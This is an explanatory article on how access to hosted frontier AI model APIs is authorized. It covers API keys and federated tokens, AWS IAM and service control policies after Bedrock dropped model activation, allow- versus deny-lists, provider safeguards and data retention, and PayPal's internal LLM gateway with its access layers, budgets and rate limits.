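# Who may use a frontier AI model: cloud permissions, approval gates and tiered access for model APIs

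## How a request to a hosted model is authorized

A foundation model API is a network service through which programs send prompts to a large AI model that someone else hosts. The host may be the company that trained the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud company that sells access to other firms' models, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Most businesses that use the strongest ("frontier") models reach them this way and never hold a copy, so the host's systems must determine whether to answer each request.

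There are two designs for deciding who may use a hosted model. In the first, the customer opens an ordinary account, and the customer's own administrator writes rules about which staff and programs may call which model. The second adds an approval gate, in which the developer, the cloud company or a government must first accept the customer for that particular model or capability.

When OpenAI opened its first API in June 2020, to serve the text model GPT-3, it admitted only approved customers. It also reviewed every application before it went live, asking how open-ended it was, who would use it and what its builder planned to do about misuse. OpenAI hosted GPT-3 rather than publishing it partly to make money, but also so that it could tighten access later if a use turned out to be harmful. The waiting list lasted seventeen months. In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards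 and let developers in supported countries sign up immediately, though it still reviewed applications before launch. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) interpreted this as a sign that OpenAI thought the model was safe enough, and easy enough to monitor, to spread more widely. Soon afterwards, Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named the practice and set out the theory behind it. A developer that hosts a model can give people access to some of its abilities and not others, and can control both what they do with the model and whether they can alter or copy it. The developer loses this control once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because whoever holds them can remove the safeguards by retraining, pass copies on and run the model where the developer can neither monitor its use nor revoke access.

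### Proving who is calling

An insurer might have a program that reads incoming claims letters and sends each one to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Each request must carry a credential. The simplest is an API key, a long secret string that anyone who obtains it can use. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes three kinds of key. A personal key carries its owner's permissions and stops working when the owner leaves the organization. A service account key belongs to a named non-human identity, which suits a program that several people maintain. The older workspace key is tied to a workspace (a subdivision of the customer's account with its own members and settings) instead of an owner, so it keeps working after the employee who created it leaves. Administrators can set keys to expire, after as little as three hours, or to last indefinitely.

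Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored secret. If the insurer's program runs on Google's cloud, Google can already identify the program and issues it a short-lived signed token stating its identity. The program sends this token to Anthropic, which checks the signature against Google's public keys. Anthropic then compares the token's contents with a rule in which the insurer's administrator has specified the issuer, the program and the service account it may act as. If they match, Anthropic sends back its own token, which the program attaches to its requests. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, this second token lasts an hour by default, and an administrator can set any lifetime from a minute to a day, as long as it doesn't far exceed that of the Google token. OpenAI has a similar scheme and specifies that a token's permissions can never exceed those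 of its service account.

This is safer than using keys. A stolen token works for only minutes or hours, and Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* adds that the audit log records each exchange and request under a particular service account, whereas a shared key would make them hard to tell apart. But if the insurer keeps a permanent password that can produce Google tokens, the old risk returns. Better authentication also doesn't determine whether the insurer should have access to the model. Anthropic gives keys and federated tokens the same access to its endpoints, so a dishonest customer with a secure identity system gets the same service as an honest one.

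### A worked policy

After the host identifies the caller, it determines what that caller may do. This step is called authorization, and clouds handle it with their general system for identity and access management (IAM). An IAM policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying an action on a resource.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the most explicit rules. Apart from an account's owner login (the "root user"), nobody may do anything until a policy allows it (AWS, 2025). A matching deny in any applicable policy overrides any allows. A company can also set a service control policy (SCP) for all or part of its organization. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, both the user's own policy and the SCP must allow an action, so an SCP can limit permissions but not grant them.

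Suppose the insurer moves its program to Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for hosted models, where ordinary permissions of this kind control access. The program now runs under a role, an identity it takes on temporarily. The insurer might use the policy below, which is adapted from the patterns in AWS's *Implementing least privilege access for Amazon Bedrock* and shown without AWS's punctuation for readability.

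```
Organization's SCP
  Allow   everything
  Deny    calling any model except Anthropic's and Amazon's

Claims program's role
  Allow   calling Anthropic's and Meta's models
  Deny    calling Claude Fable 5
```

Four calls from the same program then come out like this:

| Model called | Role's policy | Organization's SCP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Claude Opus model | Allow | Allow | Goes ahead |
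| An Amazon model | No matching statement | Allow | Refused |
| Claude Fable 5 | Allow and deny | Allow | Refused |
| A Meta model | Allow | Allow and deny | Refused |

The call to the Amazon model fails because it lacks an allow, even though nobody in the company has forbidden it. The call to Claude Fable 5 fails because of the explicit deny, and adding a second allow would change nothing. The Meta call fails because of head office's SCP. Whoever manages the claims program evidently wanted Meta's models and wrote a valid allow for them, but only someone with authority over the SCP can lift the restriction. A large company can therefore let hundreds of teams manage their own permissions and still keep out all of a supplier's models.

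Developers that sell model access directly have built smaller permission systems of the same type. On OpenAI's platform, a customer divides its account into projects and gives people roles within them. OpenAI explains that a request made with an API key goes through only if both the key and the user's project role carry the required permission. An administrator can also give a project an allow-list, which limits its programs to the models named, or a deny-list, which lets them call any model available to the organization except those named. The choice matters most when a new model comes out, because a project with a deny-list can use it immediately, while one with an allow-list has to wait for the administrator to add it.

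### Safeguards and records

A request that passes all of these checks can still go unanswered. Frontier models have safeguards, which include both training and automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. This is the first stage that depends on the content of the request, since the earlier checks depend on who sent it and which model it is for.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this looks to a developer. When a filter stops a request, the API returns a successful response (HTTP status 200) with a field marking it as a refusal and usually another naming the category, such as cyber or biological harm. A program that checks only for error codes will therefore treat the refusal as a success, even though the text is missing. Developers can have the refused request sent to another Claude model, and the response then names the model that answered. Anthropic acknowledges that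 harmless security and life-science work sometimes sets off the filters. It charges for a refusal on biological grounds even when no output has appeared, because it measures few false alarms in that category, but it does not charge for a cyber refusal at the same stage.

According to AWS's documentation, a request to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock can be blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy even if the caller has all the required IAM permissions. The customer's administrator cannot simply grant an exemption. A security firm that needs fewer refusals has to ask the developer, through schemes such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak.

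The last stage determines what data the host keeps. By default, OpenAI holds abuse-monitoring logs, which can include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Many customers with confidential material want zero data retention (ZDR), which means the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering the request. They need OpenAI's approval to get it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep material flagged by its safety systems for up to two years, even under ZDR. Anthropic also requires 30 days' retention for the Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models on every platform. On its own API, a request to Claude Fable 5 fails with an error if the customer's settings don't meet that requirement.

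Providers want records because some misuse is invisible in a single request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who probe the safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across several accounts. To reduce the conflict between privacy and oversight, OpenAI proposes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests and send OpenAI staff only a warning of the type of activity, without the text. If this works well, it would reduce the conflict considerably, but OpenAI was still testing the system with early customers when it announced it in August 2026.

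### Eligible, or permitted?

"Access control" for AI involves two decisions that people who argue about it often confuse. The provider, the cloud company or the state decides whether a customer is eligible for the model at all, and the record of that decision is called an entitlement. The customer's administrator decides which of the customer's people and programs may use the model, and the result is called a permission.

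OpenAI's *Model, tool, and data controls with Terraform* shows how permissions and entitlements interact. (Terraform is a tool for managing cloud settings as text files.) An administrator can put a model on a project's allow-list only if the organization can already see that model, so the list can narrow an entitlement but not create one. If a developer's call fails because a permission is missing, the developer can ask a colleague for it, but getting a missing entitlement requires an application to another company, perhaps with documents attached.

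In the research literature, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) also groups different kinds of control together. It surveys twenty ways of governing a model at the moment someone uses it, including "licensing and access control". That category covers Amazon's IAM roles, OpenAI's usage tiers, which depend on how much the customer has paid, and Google's consent procedure for certain advanced models. All three restrict access, but IAM roles would not stop a customer that is itself the problem, because the customer assigns them.

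Ansari is more careful about identity, noting that the large providers know which account is calling but that this falls short of the know-your-customer checks banks use to verify who a client is and what it does. Ansari considers twelve types of adversary (four roles, such as user or deployer, at three levels of capability) and finds account identity relevant to six of them and adequate against two.

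### The opening case for each design

The main arguments for leaving access to IAM are speed and consistency. A company that already governs its databases and storage through IAM can govern models with the same tools and staff, and nobody has to fill in a form. The company can review rules written as text like any other code, and Terraform tools report settings changed without the administrator's knowledge. Changes usually take effect faster than a committee could approve them; OpenAI advises allowing up to 30 minutes for a new role to spread through its systems. If the goal is to keep a customer's interns, contractors and runaway scripts away from an expensive or sensitive model, an outside approver would probably add little.

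IAM enforces the policies a customer writes but does not assess the customer, so a criminal group that opens an account can grant itself broad permissions. Safeguards and monitoring may later detect the group from the content of its requests, but keeping a dangerous capability from certain people in the first place requires checking who they are before they get access. For the most capable systems, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would grant access only on grounds such as legitimate need and organizational responsibility, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access, so that every use can be traced to someone accountable.

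To get approval, an applicant has to explain its business to a supplier that may also be a competitor, then wait for someone to review the explanation. Reviewers are scarce. In 2020, OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants for its academic access program and started with a very limited number of researchers.

Shevlane also took seriously the concern that developers who decide who gets access may decide badly, or in their own commercial interest, and answer to no one. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that giving everyone the model would not spread power in the way people assume, since each user could use the model but would have no say over how others use it. The second point seems right as far as it goes, but the first depends on somebody building the outside framework. Until they do, a refused customer can appeal only to the company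 that refused it.

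## Amazon Bedrock replaces model activation with ordinary permissions

Until October 2025, users needed an IAM permission to call a model on Amazon Bedrock, and someone also had to switch the model on for their account. The 2024 edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock User Guide* describes the procedure. An employee with the right permissions opened the Model Access page in the Bedrock console (the website where customers manage the service), ticked the models the account needed and saved the request. The page also showed each model's license agreement, which AWS advised customers to read first. The model became available to every user in the account a few minutes later, and any call made before then returned an error. Customers could do this only by hand in the console, so a company with many accounts had to repeat the steps in each one.

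For most models, the page only recorded the customer's own choice and was not an approval gate, even though customers "requested" access there. AWS granted requests within minutes, and only Anthropic's models required customers to describe their intended use.

AWS removed model activation in two steps. On August 19, 2025, it turned on OpenAI's two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download) for all Bedrock customers. It added that all new serverless models, which run on machines AWS manages, would launch the same way (*Amazon Bedrock now provides simplified access to OpenAI open weight models*, 2025). On October 15, it extended default access to all serverless models in the commercial regions, which exclude special areas such as the one for the US government (*Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models*, 2025). AWS also removed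 the Model Access page and PutFoundationModelEntitlement, the permission and API call behind it.

AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* gives two reasons for the change. The change made Bedrock consistent with other AWS services, which use standard access controls and have no separate dashboard for switching on each item. It also let developers use a model without setup. AWS said this would speed up development "dramatically" but gave no figures.

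AWS promised that models a customer had already blocked through IAM policies or SCPs would stay blocked. That is true of policies that deny calls to a model, but policies on the PutFoundationModelEntitlement permission no longer have any effect. Some companies may have reserved that permission for a central team and given developers broad permission to call models, knowing that only the models the team had switched on would work. At any such company, developers could call every model from October 15. AWS told companies that had relied on the page to write IAM policies or SCPs instead.

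### What happens on a first call

Suppose a developer at the insurer calls a Cohere model that nobody in the account has used before. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells its models through AWS Marketplace, AWS's store for other companies' software, so the insurer needs a subscription. Bedrock now starts one in the background. Setup can take up to 15 minutes, and the developer's calls may succeed in the meantime, according to AWS's *Request access to models*.

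The subscription requires the developer's role to have permission to subscribe on the Marketplace and the account to have a valid payment method. Anthropic's models also require a form, described below. If anything is missing, the subscription fails and later calls return an access-denied error. After somebody fixes the problem, the subscription can take another two minutes. Once it completes, anyone in the account with permission to call the model can do so, even without Marketplace permissions.

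The first call also counts as acceptance of the model's license agreement. The old page displayed the agreement next to the box that the user ticked. Now a developer who tries a model out of curiosity can commit the insurer to terms that its lawyers have never read. AWS advises companies that want to read the terms first to block the model, review the agreement and then lift the block. This only works if the company sets up the block before any of its developers call the model.

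Denying permission to subscribe doesn't reliably block a model. Bedrock starts the subscription automatically, so the first call can succeed. Later calls fail only while nobody else in the account has subscribed, and a subscription made in one region makes the model available in all of them. Many models also have no subscription to deny. AWS's *Use product ID condition keys to control access* lists eleven providers that don't sell their Bedrock models through the Marketplace, including Amazon itself, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI.

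Deleting the license agreement fails for a simpler reason, which is that the next call creates it again.

Denying bedrock:InvokeModel, the action of calling the model, does block its use. AWS checks this permission on each call, whether or not a subscription exists. AWS's *Identity-based policy examples for Amazon Bedrock* says that denying it also automatically blocks other ways of calling the model, such as Converse, Bedrock's common format for conversations with different models.

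Restricting who can subscribe is still useful for controlling purchases. AWS's *How do I resolve "Access denied" errors* includes a policy that lets a role subscribe only to named products, and only when Bedrock makes the request on the role's behalf. A developer with this policy can start using an approved model but can't buy unrelated software from the Marketplace.

### Three policies and a new model

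With the activation page gone, access to models depends on how a company writes its policies. AWS's examples follow three patterns. Suppose the insurer has three teams, each with its own AWS account, and applies a different pattern to each. Developers in marketing and underwriting have roles that allow almost everything, so the SCPs on their accounts restrict their access.

```
Claims: role's policy
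  Allow   calling Claude Sonnet 4.5

Marketing: SCP on the account
  Allow   everything
  Deny    all Bedrock actions on DeepSeek's models

Underwriting: SCP on the account
  Allow   everything
  Deny    calling anything except Amazon's Nova models
          and Claude Sonnet 4.5
```

An engineer can easily undo the claims team's policy by accident, because AWS combines the permissions that a role's policies allow. If the engineer attaches AmazonBedrockFullAccess, a ready-made AWS policy, to fix an unrelated problem, the role can call every model. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records that AWS updated this policy on October 7, 2025, a week before the main change, to give access to all serverless models by default.

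Marketing has a deny-list, while Underwriting has an allow-list whose key statement is a deny. That statement uses the policy element NotResource, so it applies to everything except the items listed. AWS had only recently made NotResource available in SCPs when it retired the activation page.

One Monday, a supplier the insurer has never dealt with launches a model on Bedrock, and Amazon releases a new version of Nova. This is what happens when each team tries them that day:

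| Team | New supplier's model | New Nova model |
|---|---|---|
| Claims (one model allowed) | Refused | Refused |
| Marketing (deny-list) | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Underwriting (allow-list) | Refused | Goes ahead |

Marketing can use the new supplier's model before anyone at the insurer has considered it. If the supplier sells through the Marketplace, the first call also starts a subscription and accepts the license. Underwriting has to wait for an administrator to allow the model, which could take an hour or a month depending on the company. Underwriting can use the new Nova model because its policy allows the whole family with a wildcard, "amazon.nova-\*". An allow-list written this way also approves a supplier's future models. The insurer could list exact versions instead, but then somebody would have to edit the policy for each update.

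AWS recommends the allow-list. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities*, which introduced NotResource for SCPs, points out that a deny-list needs continual updating as new models appear. An allow-list also needs updating whenever a team wants a new model, but a developer will complain if an administrator forgets, while a missed update to a deny-list will probably go unnoticed.

Allow-lists are harder to write, however. AWS's shortest example denies all Bedrock actions on everything except Nova models. As written, this also stops developers from managing other Bedrock resources, such as content filters. AWS avoids this in its least-privilege guidance by denying only the two actions that call a model.

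Inference profiles also complicate permissions. A profile is an alternative name for a model that lets AWS send a request to whichever region has capacity, and IAM treats it as a separate resource. The US Census Bureau's *Governance through Service Control Policies*, dated January 2026, describes a planned allow-list for the bureau's own accounts. The list starts from seven entries approved by the bureau's information security office, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Titan family. The policy needs thirteen patterns to cover them because most of the models appear both under their own name and as a profile. Without the profile patterns, the policy would refuse calls that used profiles, even for approved models.

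The bureau's draft also shows how easy it is to get such a policy wrong. It uses the pattern "claude-4-5-sonnet", but AWS's identifier is "claude-sonnet-4-5", so the policy would block a model the bureau had approved. The guide warns that patterns must match exactly and recommends testing on a trial group of accounts first. This mistake only restricts access, but the same mistake in a deny-list would leave an unwanted model available without producing an error message.

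*Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, from the cloud security vendor Sonrai Security, disagrees with AWS and favors a comprehensive deny-list as simpler and shorter. That seems reasonable for a company that objects to only a few providers, such as DeepSeek. A company whose lawyers must read every license before a model is used needs an allow-list, even if it is awkward to write.

### Two endpoints, two sets of actions

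AWS's examples from October 2025 are now incomplete because Bedrock added a second endpoint for requests, bedrock-mantle, that December. The new endpoint supports programs written for OpenAI's API, and later gained support for those written for Anthropic's. AWS's *Making inference requests* lists separate permissions for bedrock-mantle and the original endpoint, bedrock-runtime.

Policies for bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle also identify models differently. On bedrock-runtime, the action is bedrock:InvokeModel and the resource is the model or its profile. On bedrock-mantle, according to AWS, the action is bedrock-mantle:CreateInference and the resource is a project within the customer's account. To single out a model there, a policy must add a condition on bedrock-mantle:Model, which holds the model's name.

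A company that wants to restrict a model everywhere must therefore cover both. Marketing's SCP denies "bedrock:\*" on DeepSeek's models, but it does not apply to bedrock-mantle. Underwriting's allow-list does not apply there either, so its developers could call the new supplier's model through that endpoint on Monday if the model was available there. Claims does not have this gap because its role has no permission for bedrock-mantle.

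Sonrai Security published a deny-list with one statement for each endpoint. When it tested the list by calling a DeepSeek model through both endpoints, AWS refused both calls. But Sonrai's suggested allow-list, which blocks only models other than Claude, seems to have the same gap as underwriting's. It identifies a model by its resource name, and the resource in a bedrock-mantle request is a project. AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Bedrock* covers only the original "bedrock" actions, so a customer who copies its samples would leave the second endpoint unrestricted for anyone with a broad role.

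Underwriting could close the gap with another statement that denies CreateInference unless the bedrock-mantle:Model condition matches an approved name. Denying bedrock-mantle entirely might be simpler. According to *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, AWS now recommends bedrock-runtime for new applications, and only bedrock-runtime supports Guardrails, the content filters that customers configure. However, a complete ban would not suit everyone, because some models and features, including built-in web search, are available only on bedrock-mantle.

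### What stayed manual

Anthropic's models are on by default like the others, but a customer must still submit a First Time Use form before calling them. The form has fields for the company's name, website and industry, the intended users (internal, external or both), and a use-case description of up to 8,192 characters. People without a company website can give a portfolio or a GitHub profile. Customers can submit the form in the console or through the API.

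AWS grants access immediately after a customer successfully submits the form. A form submitted from the management account, which heads a company's AWS organization, covers all the accounts in that organization. Customers have to submit it again for some regions that AWS leaves off by default. Calls through bedrock-mantle don't require the form.

A form that nobody reads before granting access still leaves a record, though it can't keep out a customer who lies. AWS's *GetUseCaseForModelAccess* documents an API call that returns the submitted answers, so AWS evidently stores them. If an account later came under suspicion, an investigator could compare its stated purpose with how it had been used, and a clear mismatch would make it easier to justify closing the account. The answers would also be useful commercially, because they show which industries are using Claude through Amazon.

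The form is better understood as registration than as an approval gate. It provides little detail about use, since a large organization's single form can cover hundreds of accounts, including projects nobody had thought of when it was submitted. The exemption for bedrock-mantle is also hard to reconcile with a serious safety purpose, because customers can avoid the questions by using that endpoint.

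AWS GovCloud (US), a separate set of regions for US government agencies and their contractors, still has the Model Access page. Customers there must enable another company's model twice, first in a linked commercial account and then on the GovCloud page. For Anthropic's models they fill in a form, and AWS says it grants or denies access in GovCloud based on the answers. AWS doesn't explain in its documentation who judges the answers or by what standard.

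Outside GovCloud, AWS can also withhold a model even when it requires no form. In August 2026, the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod tried to call GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that had arrived on Bedrock the month before, and described the result in *Investigating the Cause of access_denied Errors with GPT-5.6 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The caller had an administrator's role, but AWS returned an error with the message that the model was "not available for this account" and suggested contacting its sales department. Bedrock's availability check showed that only the license agreement was missing. After Classmethod created the agreement, all four parts of the check came back normal, but AWS still refused the calls. Classmethod opened a support case, and AWS released the model to the account the next day.

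AWS was withholding an entitlement here, so no permission could grant access. Classmethod didn't learn why, and according to the article, the problem affected only some accounts. So "on by default" had at least one exception that customers could neither see in their settings nor change. Claude Mythos is a more openly acknowledged exception, with an allow-list of customers.

Classmethod then blocked the model with an SCP to see whether a developer could tell the two kinds of refusal apart. Both produced an access-denied error, and the HTTP status codes were misleading because, on the OpenAI-compatible routes, which refusal returned 401 and which returned 403 depended on the endpoint. Only the message text distinguished them. An SCP refusal included the identifier of the policy responsible, which AWS began adding in January 2026. A developer who sees that identifier can ask a colleague to change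 the policy, but has to ask AWS if the message says "not available for this account".

### Subscribing once for the whole company

Automatic subscription suits a single account better than a large organization. If the insurer has three hundred accounts, each account that uses a Marketplace model needs its own subscription and someone with permission to make purchases. A security team would prefer to give that permission to very few people.

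AWS's *Manage model subscriptions with License Manager* describes how managed entitlements address this. The insurer subscribes to a model once from its management account, and AWS automatically creates a license. The insurer then issues grants to share the license with chosen accounts. Each recipient activates its grant and can then call the model as if it had subscribed directly, without any Marketplace permissions of its own. The arrangement also covers private offers, in which the insurer has negotiated price and terms with the supplier.

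This restores some of the central control that the Model Access page used to give, and is more convenient. A central team can read the license once, accept it for the whole company and decide which accounts receive the model. But the feature covers only serverless models that need a Marketplace subscription, which excludes those from Meta, DeepSeek and Amazon. Withholding a grant also doesn't reliably block an account, because the account may still be able to subscribe for itself. The insurer would still have to deny calls to the model in any account that shouldn't have it.

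### The delay removed and the default reversed

AWS removed a short delay. Activating a model took a few minutes, plus the time to find a colleague with permission to do it. This added up for large companies with many accounts and models, and a new product could fail on its first call because nobody had activated the model. But developers had not been waiting for an outside reviewer, so the change is weak evidence of how much delay a real approval gate adds.

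Companies with strict policies probably gained less than AWS's announcement implies, because only customers that don't restrict models get the full benefit. If the insurer replaces the Model Access page with an allow-list, its developers still wait for someone to approve each new model, and that person now has to edit a policy correctly instead of ticking a box.

The change also reversed the default for those customers. Under the old system, a developer with broad permissions could use only the models that somebody had switched on. Now the same developer can use nearly everything in the catalog and gets access to new models automatically. A new employee with no permissions still can't call any model, but AWS advises customers to start with its ready-made policies and narrow them later, and many companies are slow to do so. A small company may have nobody who knows how to write a service control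 policy (SCP), and an account outside an AWS organization can't have one, so it has to rely on the policies of its individual users and roles.

The change made very little difference to dangerous customers, who could tick the boxes on the old page as easily as anyone else. But it removed a check that companies had on their own staff. AWS could have kept that check simply by adding one setting that left new models off until an administrator approved them. An allow-list has the same effect, but only for customers who know they need one, get the patterns exactly right and remember to cover the second endpoint.

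## A company's own gateway for its developers

Bedrock's permissions apply only to Bedrock, so a company that also buys models elsewhere has to write its rules again in each system. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by PayPal employees, describes how the payments company avoids this. PayPal sends requests from its staff and applications through one internal service, the Cosmos LLM Gateway, which passes them on to several model vendors. It built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source program for relaying network traffic.

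When applications connect directly to vendors, long-lived vendor keys spread through the company, and nobody can reliably link a call to the person who authorized it. PayPal's developers instead present an internal token tied to their corporate identity, and only the gateway handles vendor credentials. Developers can keep using the request formats of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because the gateway translates between them.

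The gateway treats three questions separately: who may use which model, how much they may spend, and how fast they may send requests.

### One request, layer by layer

Suppose the insurer copies PayPal's design, and a developer in its claims unit asks a coding agent to fix a bug with a Claude Opus model. The agent sends the request with the developer's token. The gateway authenticates the developer, reads the model's name from the request and applies PayPal's six access layers. The settings here are invented:

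| Layer | Who controls it | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog | Platform administrators | Model is listed | Continues |
| Leader restriction | Platform administrators | Open to everyone under the chief information officer | Continues, because the developer is |
| Business-unit list | Platform administrators | Open to claims and underwriting | Continues |
| Business-unit switch | The claims unit's administrator | Left on | Continues |
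| Limited access | Platform administrators | No roster, because the model is on general release | Continues |
| Pilot | Platform administrators | Developer is not enrolled | Doesn't apply |

Each layer can only narrow the access that the layers above it allow, except for some pilots. The claims administrator can switch the model off for claims but can't switch it back on if a platform administrator has locked it. SCPs follow the same principle on AWS.

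The gateway obtains a credential for the vendor only after these checks. It then checks the developer's rate and spending limits, translates the request if necessary and sends it. Obtaining the credential before checking spending makes little difference, because the developer never receives the credential and the gateway does not send the request until the spending check passes.

If an access layer refuses the request, the developer gets the same 404 error as someone who has mistyped the model's name. This stops staff from discovering a model that the company is testing in secret, but it also leaves a developer unsure whether to correct the spelling or ask for permission. The gateway's operators can find the reason in its logs. AWS made the opposite choice when it began stating in its refusals which policy caused them.

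### Rosters and pilots

PayPal can release a new model first to a roster of named people, in a trial with its own budget and end date. The roster is an ordinary narrowing layer, so the gateway refuses everyone outside it, and adding someone doesn't cancel a restriction higher up. When the trial ends, an administrator clears the roster and the model becomes generally available.

Pilots can break the narrowing rule. A pilot enrolls people in a few groups for a fixed period, and each group has its own list of models. Administrators can run it in "shadow" mode, where the gateway only logs what it would have decided, or make it authoritative, so that it replaces the usual decision for the people enrolled. If the insurer had closed the Opus model to marketing, it could still let five marketing staff try it for a month without changing the rule for everyone else.

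This is convenient, but it makes a restriction in PayPal's system weaker than an explicit deny on AWS, which no allow can override. An auditor of the insurer's gateway would have to read the pilots as well as the restrictions to know who could use the model. The gateway does at least record every policy change, and pilots expire.

### Rules that follow the reporting chain

PayPal attaches its model restrictions to leaders instead of teams. A rule might open a model to the chief information officer's organization, which includes everyone below that officer in the company directory. If an insurer with such a rule moved its claims technology department from the chief information officer to the chief risk officer, the department's developers would lose the model once the gateway picked up the new reporting chain. Without anyone editing a policy, they would also gain access to whatever is open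 to the risk organization, and their budgets would change.

Somebody would have to correct a list of teams after every such move, and at a company with thousands of developers they would eventually forget. But the design handles team moves better than it handles leaders leaving. If the chief information officer resigns, somebody presumably has to put the successor's name in the rule. Until then, an allow-list would match nobody and a deny-list would block nobody. When access moves automatically, nobody asks whether a particular developer needs it, so a company would probably want a named roster for its most sensitive models.

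These rules cover people, including those who work through an internal agent platform. When someone uses the platform, the gateway accepts a signed token that identifies both the user and the platform, and charges the user's budget. The platform can't switch the charge to another user.

Applications use a separate credential tied to their registration with the company, and the gateway records usage under the application's name. A program that answers customers' phone calls has no manager, so a leader rule couldn't match it. It also shouldn't stop working because the engineer who wrote it has changed jobs or used up a monthly allowance. Sasidharan and colleagues give much less detail about how registration limits an application's choice of models. This omission is significant because PayPal has hundreds of AI uses in production, including voice support for customers.

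### Budgets and rate limits

The gateway keeps a running total of each person's spending on each model by day, week and month. A budget applies to a single model or to a tag, such as "frontier" or "open-weight", that can cover models from several vendors. The gateway adds up the relevant totals and divides by the limit:

```
Limit on frontier models      $400 a month
Spent on a Claude model       $250
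Spent on a Gemini model       $150

Share used = (250 + 150) / 400 = 100%
```

A developer who reaches the monthly spending limit can't call a frontier model again until next month, but can keep using an open-weight one. A typical rule also sends a warning email at 90% of the limit. The gateway can price a request only after it finishes, so a developer just under the limit could start several expensive requests at once and exceed it.

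Spending totals exist before any rule does, so a new budget counts money already spent. If the insurer introduced a $300 cap on the twentieth of the month, this developer would be over it immediately. PayPal therefore tries new limits in shadow mode first.

A business unit cannot widen its access to models, but it can request a spending cap above the company's standard one, up to any maximum that the platform administrators have locked. Some increases take effect automatically, while others need approval from a platform administrator, who cannot approve their own request. This approval gate controls spending rather than eligibility for a model.

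Per-minute rate limits protect shared capacity. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* describes token quotas that apply to a whole account, so without a further limit, one team's faulty script could use up the quota for every team in the account.

Both kinds of limit are useful against waste and runaway agents, but they protect poorly against deliberate misuse, because someone can ask a dangerous question for a few cents and needs to ask it only once.

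### PayPal's figures

PayPal measured the gateway's speed in a benchmark and reported the rest from its own operations in September 2026:

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Added delay | Median 4 ms; 11 ms or less for 99% of requests | Benchmark |
| Failed requests | None, at up to 2,262 requests a second | Benchmark |
| Developers | More than 12,000 | Company's count |
| Traffic | Millions of requests and about 200 billion tokens a day | Company's count |
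| Models | More than 100 | Company's count |
| Availability | 99.999% | Company's own indicator |
| Wait for access to a new model | None given | |

The benchmark used a simulated vendor that always took 110 milliseconds to answer. Doubling the load barely changed the delay the gateway added. But all the simulated users shared one credential, which the gateway had already checked and cached, and the measurement left out translating responses. Sasidharan and colleagues say the path they tested covered authentication, model lookup, credential handling and request rewriting, and warn that the delay in production depends on which policies are switched on. So the 4 milliseconds probably don't include the full delay from budgets and other controls. Even several times that delay would be hard to notice when a model takes seconds to answer.

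The production figures are plausible, but PayPal doesn't explain how it measured them. It reports 99.999% availability, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year, but doesn't define the indicator or give the period it covers.

PayPal also doesn't report how long a developer waits for a new model. Adding one requires a change to the catalog but no new code, and the change takes effect within one "publication cycle" of unstated length. The closest figure is in Google Cloud's customer story *PayPal*, which claims that model deployment time fell from weeks to minutes. The claim isn't independent, because it comes from Srinivasan Manoharan, a PayPal director and co-author of the gateway paper. It also covers only the time engineers need to put a model into service, so a developer could still wait weeks for the company to approve the model.

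### What it adds to cloud permissions

The gateway's clearest advantage over IAM is that one policy can cover all vendors. PayPal, for example, can apply a single rule to Claude and Gemini, which it reaches through Google's cloud, and to the open-weight models it runs itself. The catalog also restores the check AWS removed in October 2025, because staff can't call a new model until an administrator adds it.

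Gateways are no longer the only way to attribute model costs to individual people. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports cost allocation by IAM user and role* (2026) announced in April that customers could divide their Bedrock bill that way. AWS reports only daily totals for each type of usage, while PayPal's gateway records the price of every request. AWS customers who want per-request detail need separate logs.

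A gateway can make it harder to attribute requests to individual developers. According to AWS, Bedrock treats the gateway's role as the caller unless the gateway assumes a role separately for each user. Without those separate roles, the cloud's own rules about individual developers would have no effect on requests sent through the gateway.

Until very recently, spending limits were a real advantage of a company's own gateway, because AWS had none for individuals. AWS re:Post's *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock* describes a workaround from that time, in which a customer's own system tracked each person's spending and then added an IAM deny. AWS's standard budget tool was too slow to stop a runaway agent. It updates at most three times a day, and Bedrock charges take about 24 hours to appear, according to *雲端 AI 成本難以歸因* (2026), published in November by the Taiwanese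 outlet 商傳媒.

On December 1, AWS announced cost controls for its Amazon Bedrock Gateway. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that administrators can choose the models that each user or group may call and set a dollar limit for each. AWS's Chinese press release, *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能，让企业更有信心在生产环境中规模化部署AI*, adds that the limits apply before a request reaches the model. A company that gets all its models from Bedrock now has much less reason to build its own gateway.

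A gateway takes a lot of work to build. PayPal's has about 52,000 lines of code, plus tests. Free software can do part of the job. Envoy AI Gateway, for example, offers token-based rate limits and automatic switching between vendors. PayPal tried an existing product first but rejected it, partly because it couldn't enforce budgets for individuals and organizations. Building a gateway is easier to justify for a company with 12,000 developers than for one with fifty.

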